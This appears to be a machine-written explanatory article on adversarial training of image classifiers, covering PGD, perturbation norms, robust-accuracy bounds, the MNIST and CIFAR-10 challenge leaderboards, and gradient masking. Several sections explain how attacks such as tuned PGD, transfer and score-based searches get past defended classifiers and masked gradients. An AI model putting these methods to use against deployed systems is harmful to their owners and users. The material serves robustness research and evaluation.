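# Do second-order and gradient-free attacks defeat adversarially trained image classifiers?

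## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier puts it in a different class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) introduced the term and showed that an imperceptible, deliberately computed perturbation could change a network's prediction on a test image. It also showed that other networks, with different layers or training data, often misclassified the same perturbed image.

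Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. The developer generates altered images while the classifier is learning and trains it to label them correctly. The standard version generates these images with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that uses the slope, or gradient, of the model's error to find changes that increase it. Researchers usually test the finished classifier with similar gradient-following searches, but a model that withstands these may still be easy to fool by other means. Second-order attacks, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs, can test for this weakness. How much damage they do depends on which changes the attacker may make and how researchers count successes.

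### Perturbation sets and norms

An image is a list of brightness values, with one value per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. Most papers scale these values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some keep the range 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 in one paper is the same as a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) in another. Three datasets recur in this research: MNIST, greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total); CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes; and ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes.

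Take an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y. The perturbation set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) count x + δ as adversarial if δ lies in S, the new pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and the classifier's top class is no longer y. In a targeted attack, the top class must also be one particular wrong class. S has to be small because an attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

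S usually contains all changes whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε. The ℓp norm is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and letting p grow without limit gives ℓ∞. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and remarked that none of these three measures matches human perception perfectly. The table gives all four measures for two changes to an MNIST image.

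| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.3 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.3 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 8.4 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 235.2 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 784 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 permits the uniform change, whose Euclidean length is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, but forbids the single white pixel. An ℓ2 limit of 2 does the opposite. A change of length 2 is only about 0.07 per pixel when spread evenly over all 784 pixels, but it can turn four black pixels completely white. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and training within the ℓ∞ limit never includes an image with a black pixel turned white. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to dense perturbations, which spread across the image, might be substantially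 weaker against sparse ones, which the available benchmarks do not cover.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack defeats a defence only if its perturbations stay within the set that the defence claims to withstand. Fooling the model with changes outside that set is informative but does not disprove the claim. Carlini and colleagues also point out that the tolerable radius depends on the images. People can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. The customary ℓ∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

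### How PGD training works

A classifier computes one number per class, the logits z₁, …, zₖ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If a perturbation swaps the first two logits, the probability falls to 0.24, the loss rises to 1.41 and the predicted label changes. Because the loss changes continuously, an attacker can tell whether a small perturbation helps before the label flips.

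Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that goal with a min-max objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimisation to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no allowed change could fool the network. The exact inner maximum is infeasible to compute for large networks, so in practice developers use an attack to approximate it.

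Early attacks were too slow for this. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), recalled that training on adversarial examples had been impractical because it needed an expensive constrained optimisation in the inner loop. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step: it moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large ε overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD, which takes many smaller steps:

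xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point in it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel began at 0.5 and ε is 0.3, a step that would take it to 0.805 leaves it at 0.8. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack follows the gradient instead of its sign, and projection shrinks any δ longer than ε to length ε.

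The loss can have many peaks within S, so where the climb ends depends on where it starts. PGD therefore usually starts at a random point in S, and a careful tester runs it from several such points and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 100 steps from one random start left 91.8% of test images correctly labelled, and 20 restarts left 89.3%.

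PGD training puts this search inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point of its perturbation set.
3. Run a fixed number of PGD steps against the network's current weights. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, and seven steps of 2 within a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, for CIFAR-10.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
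5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every weight update because the weights have changed since the last one. It needs no restarts during training, since each image is attacked again in later epochs from a new random start. The attack slows training because it adds forward and backward passes through the network, seven of each per weight update on CIFAR-10.

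Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the best perturbation changes as the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable functions by showing that the gradient at an exact inner maximum can be used to reduce the whole min-max objective. Real networks don't meet these conditions, because common components have kinks where no derivative exists and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training. The method also needs a large enough network, because small ones trained this way ended up predicting the same class for every image.

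PGD training made an MNIST network much more robust to FGSM, which cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 6.4% but that of the PGD-trained one only to 95.6%. Robustness was harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. The PGD-trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design, and its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

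### What the attacker sees and what the attack uses

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute any gradient. Some black-box attackers can send images to the model and see a score for each class, while others see only the predicted label. *Back in Black* (2021) treats the label-only attacker as more restricted. An attacker who cannot query the model at all can still use a transfer attack, which involves computing adversarial images on a substitute model and trying them on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

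An attack's order describes the information its procedure uses, which may be less than the attacker can access. A zero-order attack uses only the model's outputs, a first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss, and a second-order attack also uses or approximates the curvature, which is how the gradient changes from point to point. For an MNIST image, the Hessian matrix, which describes this curvature in full, has 784 × 784 entries, or more than 600,000.

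An attacker's access to a model does not determine the order of the attack. An attacker who holds the weights may still ignore the gradients, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues did in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) when they suspected that the gradients of several defended models were misleading. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. The plain form of this estimate fails when the attacker sees only labels, because most small changes leave the label the same. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Wieland Brendel and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that works with labels alone. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves in random steps along the boundary between two labels, towards the original image. Transfer attacks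 are harder to classify by order. Mądry and colleagues class them as zero-order because the attacker gets no gradients from the target, but the attacker may well have used the gradients of a substitute model.

A white-box attacker can run every attack that a black-box attacker can, so in principle a good gradient-based attack should do at least as well as one that uses only the model's outputs. When a gradient-free attack does better, Carlini and colleagues take this as strong evidence of gradient masking, where following the model's gradients fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

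### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Ideally, researchers would measure the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every perturbation in S. S contains far too many perturbations to try, so they instead report robust accuracy under a named attack, which is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after that attack perturbs them.

Measured robust accuracy is always at least as high as the true value. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack missed it. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary test accuracy, where sampling error can go in either direction. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0%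 under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Certified accuracy provides this bound: it is the share of test images for which someone has proved that no allowed perturbation changes a correct prediction. For one MNIST model, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a robust accuracy of 93.96% under their strongest combination of attacks, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Few models have bounds this close, and for most models researchers can only approach the true value from above, with more and better attacks.

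Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators who use several attacks to take the worst result for each image and then average over the images, because an attacker needs to succeed only once per image. Suppose a model labels 100 unaltered images correctly. One attack fools it on 50 of them, and another fools it on 45, including 6 on which the first attack failed. Separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 50% and 55%. Together they fool the model on 56 images, so its robust accuracy against both is 44%. Averaging each attack's results first and then taking the lower figure would give 50%, because it leaves out those 6 images.

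AutoAttack, a test that Croce and Hein proposed and many papers now report, counts an image as correctly labelled only if it withstands all four of the test's attacks. Two are variants of PGD that set their own step size. The third, FAB, is also gradient-based and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a gradient-free random search that uses the class scores. On one CIFAR-10 model in their study, the four attacks separately left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of test images correctly labelled. Together they left 29.35%.

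This is still an upper bound, and it describes a single radius. Scionis and colleagues argue for recording the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds for each image, then plotting accuracy against radius. They found that changing the radius from the usual one moved 17 defences at least five places in the ranking on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm.

Most published comparisons still use AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 classified 93.6% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary classifier on record reached 99.5% on unaltered images.

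## The argument that resisting PGD means resisting other attacks

Mądry and colleagues argued that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand nearly every other attack then in use. Other researchers later repeated this claim as if it were settled. Yan and Ng (2021), for example, gave it in *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* as a reason why PGD is so widely used to evaluate defences.

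### The steps of the argument

PGD can stop at any of the loss's many peaks, and Mądry and colleagues measured how much those peaks differ in height. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they were much lower on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones.

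The runs had not all ended in the same place. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The surface therefore had many separate peaks of similar height. From this Mądry and colleagues reasoned as follows:

1. PGD reaches peaks of similar height wherever it starts. This is their experimental finding.
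2. No other attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks. They call this a conjecture. They accept that isolated higher peaks may exist, but expect first-order methods to have trouble finding them.
3. Attacks in practice are first-order, because almost all optimisation in machine learning is. They present this as a belief and compare it to cryptography, which considers only attackers with limited computing power.
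4. A network trained to resist PGD will therefore resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". They state this without a hedge, although it depends on both the conjecture and the belief.

They called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order methods for this reason. They expected networks to resist transfer attacks even better.

### The supporting experiments

Mądry and colleagues then tested their PGD-trained networks against several attacks. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 92.7% under a version that aimed for a particular wrong class, and 94.0% when PGD used a loss from Carlini and Wagner in place of cross-entropy. The most damaging attack was ordinary PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8%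 under 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss, slightly higher than the 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

Transfer attacks lowered accuracy less. The strongest left it at 95.4% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the same robust network, and about 86% against perturbations computed on a normally trained copy, just below the 87.3% on unaltered images.

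These results fit the conjecture but hardly test it, because every white-box attack in the set was either FGSM or a form of PGD with a different loss, target or number of steps. None used curvature or searched for perturbations by querying the target network.

### What similar end points can prove

The histograms of final losses cover ten images, one loss function and one norm. Mądry and colleagues also attacked the networks under ℓ2 limits, but again with PGD, so those tests could not reveal adversarial examples that PGD misses.

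PGD runs that end at the same loss may have reached the maximum, or they may have stopped on the same plateau. If the loss were nearly flat across most of the perturbation set and had one narrow spike, almost every random start would miss the spike, and 100,000 runs would end with almost the same loss. The measured runs climbed before levelling off and ended well above the loss at a random point, so the surface was not flat everywhere. There could still be a spike, particularly on the MNIST network, whose trained first layer discarded pixel values below a threshold.

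Even 100,000 starts cover very little of the space. A region half as wide as the perturbation set along each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels occupies about one part in 10²³⁶ of the set's volume. The starts are also less varied than their number suggests, because the network responds to nearly all of them in the same way even though their pixels differ. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured how far apart a robust CIFAR-10 network's logits were for different uniform random starts around the same image. The average distance was 0.38. It rose to 6.41 when they took two gradient steps from each start to move the logits in its own random direction.

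Those more varied starts also made PGD stronger. With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, they lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. Accuracy on the MNIST network barely changed, falling from 90.31% to 90.21%. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network is closer to linear, so that varied pixels already produce fairly varied outputs.

Attacks that reach similar losses can also differ in how often they succeed. An attack succeeds when it changes the predicted label, which can depend on a tiny difference in loss. If the correct class has probability 0.45 and its strongest rival 0.44, the loss is 0.80 and the attack has failed. If those probabilities are swapped, the loss is 0.82 and the attack has succeeded. The MNIST results contain many such cases. Under 100-step PGD, 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so about 250 of the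 10,000 test images had adversarial examples that a single run missed.

### First-order attacks that beat plain PGD

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues invited others to test their claims by attacking two PGD-trained networks, one in *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and the other in *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Attackers had to stay within the ℓ∞ limits used in training. The team kept the weights secret until late 2017, so early entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. It then released the weights and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. The challenge networks were trained with the same recipe as those in the paper but were not identical to them. Under a single run of 100-step PGD, the MNIST challenge network kept 92.52% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the network in the paper.

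In May 2018 Samarth Gupta submitted a first-order attack on the difference between two logits, which left 88.85% on the MNIST leaderboard, against 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack narrowly passed it that August. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, designed this attack to perturb a batch of images together, whereas PGD treats every image separately. In one version of the new attack, each image xᵢ moves according to

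xᵢ ← Π( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ] ) )

M is the number of images in the batch, between 100 and 200 in the experiments. K measures how similar two images are, and is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ, and c sets the weight of the extra terms. The first term in the sum adds the loss gradients of similar images, and the second pushes similar images apart. When c is zero, the rule is ordinary PGD. The attack never uses the curvature of the loss, so the conjecture covers it.

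On the MNIST challenge network, this attack reduced accuracy to 88.79% with 200 steps and 50 random starts, compared with 89.49% for PGD with the same settings. The gap was wider for single runs, which left accuracy at roughly 90.5% for this attack and 92.5% for PGD. On CIFAR-10, single runs left 44.98% and 45.09%, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the gap was so small because CIFAR-10 images are too complex for the batch to represent their distribution well. On a clothing classifier that they had PGD-trained themselves, the attack reduced accuracy by nearly three percentage points more than PGD did.

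A simpler change to PGD, which alters only the loss, did better still. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows why it helps with an example in which a linear classifier correctly assigns a single-number input to class 0. Increasing the number raises the logit of class 1 relative to that of class 0, but not enough to change the prediction within the perturbation limit. Decreasing the number can change the prediction to class 2. The usual margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, rises in both directions. Half of all random starts therefore move the wrong way and end at a correctly classified point, and two random starts find the adversarial example only 75% of the time. An attack that targets class 1 in one run and class 2 in the next always finds it.

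Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack aims for each wrong class in turn. They proved that it finds the best perturbation for any linear classifier with a convex perturbation set, if it runs at least once per wrong class. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and they could construct cases where ordinary PGD does better. On the challenge networks, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10.

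In the same study, Gowal and colleagues report that PGD's customary combination of sign steps, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year. They usually began with the Adam optimiser, which adapts its steps to earlier gradients, together with the margin loss and a step size that shrinks during the run. Well-tuned ordinary PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 88.21%, slightly lower than MultiTargeted did. It needed far more computation than the leaderboard's initial PGD entry, using up to 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starts rather than 100 steps from each of 50.

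No single loss seems to work best for every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared several losses on a range of defended models and found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Combining cross-entropy with a second loss in the same run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the second loss.

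The table compares attacks on the two challenge networks. When the MNIST leaderboard stopped taking entries in May 2022, the lowest accuracy on it was 88.00%. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in August 2018 with an accuracy of 44.71%, and later attacks reduced accuracy further.

| Attack | What it uses from the target | Accuracy left, MNIST | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 |
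|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | gradients | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | gradients | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | gradients | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted | gradients | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD, well tuned | gradients | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| PGD from output-diversified starts, tuned | gradients | 88.13% | 44.00% |
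| Guided Local Attack (lowest MNIST entry) | white-box access | 88.00% | – |
| Square Attack | class scores | 88.25% | – |
| SignHunter | class scores | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| Best transfer attack on the leaderboard | nothing | 92.76% | 63.39% |

### Why transfer attacks are a poor substitute for gradient-free search

Mądry and colleagues counted transfer attacks as zero-order, and their networks resisted these attacks well. But unlike a transfer attack, a gradient-free attack searches on the target itself, trying perturbations and keeping those that help.

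How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the substitute network used to compute it. On the MNIST leaderboard, the target network labelled 97.79% of images correctly when PGD perturbations were computed on one adversarially trained network, and 93.54% when they were computed against three such networks together. The best entry, which used a network trained to generate adversarial images, reduced accuracy to 92.76%. High accuracy under transfer may therefore mean only that the attacker chose a poor substitute. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of separately trained networks became less alike as the networks grew larger or trained against stronger attacks. Perturbations then transfer less well between two networks, even if both have adversarial examples.

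Transfer attacks can miss many adversarial examples that a query-based search finds. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports that SignHunter, which needs only the target's class scores, reduced the CIFAR-10 challenge network's accuracy to 47.16% with at most 5,000 queries per image. The best transfer attack on the leaderboard had reduced it to 63.39%. SignHunter's result was within 0.12 percentage points of that of a single 20-step PGD run, and SignHunter did not compute a gradient.

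Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, lowered this network's accuracy on MNIST to 88.25%, further than either PGD with 50 restarts or the Distributionally Adversarial Attack. So by January 2020, some of the strongest attacks on the network were not first-order, contrary to the belief the argument rested on. Well-tuned PGD, which does use gradients, did about as well, lowering accuracy to 88.21%.

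### How much of the conjecture survives

The conjecture was about the height of loss peaks, and Mądry and colleagues never said how much higher a peak would have to be to count as "significantly better". The leaderboards record only accuracy, so they cannot strictly refute the conjecture as worded, but they do show how many adversarial examples PGD missed.

A single PGD run missed a fair number of adversarial examples. The best attack on MNIST left accuracy 4.5 percentage points lower than one 100-step run did, and the best CIFAR-10 result in the table is 3 points below one 20-step run. Restarts accounted for most of the difference. Nearly four years of entries lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by only 1.62 points more than PGD from 50 starts did, or 162 images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 1.21 points below PGD with ten restarts. Tuning closed most of the remaining gap,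 bringing ordinary PGD within 0.21 points of the best MNIST entry and 0.51 points of the best CIFAR-10 result.

Those gaps may understate what a determined attacker could do, because each leaderboard figure comes from one submission. Taking the worst result for each image across all submissions could lower accuracy further.

On these two networks, in the norm and at the radius used in training, PGD with many restarts and a well-chosen loss came close to the strongest attacks that anyone submitted or published. The evidence does not support the wider conclusion that a PGD-trained network resists all current approaches, because nearly all of it comes from one norm and two networks. It also does not justify trusting a model just because it withstands PGD. The argument assumes that gradients lead towards adversarial examples where these exist. On a network whose gradients do not, PGD runs could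 also end at similar, low losses even if adversarial examples exist.

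## Gradient masking and how it differs from robustness

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave an early account of gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients fail to lead an attack to them. The paper also showed that a transfer attack can still find such examples. The attacker sends images to the target, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and uses the substitute's gradients to perturb images. A defence that masks the target's gradients does not affect the substitute's. An online classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images perturbed in this way.

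*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists several ways a gradient can become useless to an attacker: it may be too small or too noisy, it may point in the wrong direction, or the curvature around it may hinder the search.

Developers can cause masking without meaning to. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied MNIST classifiers trained with a privacy method that clips the training gradients and adds noise to them. On one network, with strong noise and loose clipping, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Boenisch and colleagues traced this plateau to masking, whereas earlier researchers had interpreted a similar one as a gain in robustness.

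### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity, which they called the model's obscurity to an attack f:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

L(θ) is the true adversarial risk, the average over images of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. L̂(θ, f) is the average loss that the attack f causes. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. The further drop in accuracy under a stronger attack is a lower bound on obscurity. If one attack leaves 75% of images correctly classified and another leaves 10%, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points.

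Obscurity is a broader idea than masking, because an attack can also fail through its own weakness. For example, 20 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by 10.3 points more than FGSM did, so the network's obscurity to FGSM is at least 10.3 points. Its gradients were still useful, since PGD used them to find the extra adversarial examples. Obscurity is defined for a model and an attack together, so the same model can be obscure to one attack and not to another.

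### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, all with unproven claims of white-box security. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes in three types.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Goodfellow gives a simple example, a staircase function that rounds every pixel up to the next of 255 levels:

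h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255

Rounding each pixel to the levels that ordinary image files already use leaves those images unchanged, so the classifier is as accurate as before. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every point and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can recover a useful gradient by treating the function as if it returned its input unchanged, which it nearly does. Guo and colleagues (2017) published a defence of this type that applied non-differentiable transformations to ImageNet images before classifying them. Uesato and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 15% to 0% with perturbations of at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

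**Stochastic gradients** depend on the model's random choices at test time. Xie and colleagues (2017) randomly resized and padded each image before classification. The attacker computes a gradient for one random version of the image, but the model then classifies another. Averaging the gradient over many random versions removes much of this noise. Within the same limit of 2, accuracy was 36% under the standard attack and less than 1% under the attack that Uesato and colleagues used. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that defences which inject random noise into a network often owe most of their apparent robustness to stochastic gradients.

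**Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use. They arise when a model passes an image through a long series of computations, because the gradient is a product with one factor per step. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶ and a thousand factors of 1.1 to about 10⁴¹, both outside the range of 32-bit numbers. PixelDefend, a defence by Song and colleagues (2017), uses a generative model to repair an image one pixel value at a time before classifying it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, and each repair can depend on the earlier ones. PixelDefend appeared to keep 75% accuracy at a limit of 8, but Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10%.

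### Why a small gradient proves nothing

A robust model's loss changes little anywhere in the perturbation set, so its gradients tend to be small. Small gradients are also expected from a masked model.

Two classifiers can both have zero gradient when only one of them is robust, so measuring their gradients cannot distinguish them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white makes a classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. Within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, which rounds back to 0, and lower a white one to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. The network therefore receives the same image as before, apart from a few grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. Goodfellow's 255-level staircase has the same zero gradient as rounding, but it is not robust within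 this limit, because a change of 0.3 moves a pixel by about 76 levels and almost all of the perturbation gets through.

Gradient masking can inflate the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a perturbation a model can withstand by sampling the size of the gradient at random points near an image. Goodfellow showed that CLEVER would rate a fragile network as highly robust if its input first passed through a staircase function. Robustness depends on whether the perturbation set contains any adversarial examples, including those the gradient does not lead to, and checking for those requires either another kind of search or a proof.

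### Numerical saturation of cross-entropy

Masking can come from arithmetic alone. Consider a classifier with two classes, and let g be the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one. The wrong class has probability p = 1/(1 + eᵍ), and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = p · ∇ₓz(wrong) − p · ∇ₓz(correct)

Software usually computes the second coefficient as the correct class's probability minus 1, which equals −p in exact arithmetic. If an image has a gap of 5, multiplying all the network's logits by 4 or 22 increases the gap to 20 or 110. Multiplying the logits by a positive number never changes which is largest, so every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same.

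| Logit gap | Exact value of p | Computed coefficient, wrong class | Computed coefficient, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | −6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The shrinkage alone does not harm an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because a gradient of 10⁻⁹ gives the same step as a gradient of 1. Rounding causes the problem, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and at a logit gap of 20 the computer stores the correct class's probability as exactly 1. This removes the half of the gradient that would lower the correct logit. PGD then follows only the half that raises a wrong logit, so it may move some pixels the wrong way.

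At a gap of 110, p is smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD stays where it started. Reported robust accuracy rises although the model is no harder to fool. The margin loss avoids this problem because its gradient does not contain the factor p. Uesato and colleagues preferred it to cross-entropy for the related reason that logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the image.

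### How single-step training can weaken its own attack

Adversarial training can produce gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on images perturbed with FGSM, a single-step attack. The network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues explained how this can happen. Single-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at the FGSM image, and a sufficiently flexible network can make that loss small in two very different ways. In the first, the network is robust:

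L(x_FGSM) ≈ max over δ in S of L(x + δ) ≈ 0

In the second, FGSM finds a poor perturbation and much worse ones exist:

L(x_FGSM) ≪ max over δ in S of L(x + δ)

Tramèr and colleagues call the second case a degenerate global minimum. The training objective contains only the left-hand side, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Both are possible because the weights determine both the loss on the perturbed image and the gradient that produces the perturbation. An update can therefore lower the training loss by making FGSM less effective.

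They tested this explanation on an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, that another team had adversarially trained with a single-step attack. On an ordinary Inception v3, one step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. After adversarial training, the loss surface around each image was sharply curved, so the slope at the image was a poor guide to the loss further away. The surface had not become flat, since the average gradient was larger than on the ordinary model, at 0.17 compared with 0.10.

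FGSM-style perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself made it misclassify 26.6% of 10,000 test images. A transfer attack, using perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4, raised this to 36.3%, so an attacker did better without the target's gradients than with them. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against the undefended Inception v4, giving it an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack produce worse perturbations, as well as teaching the network to resist it.

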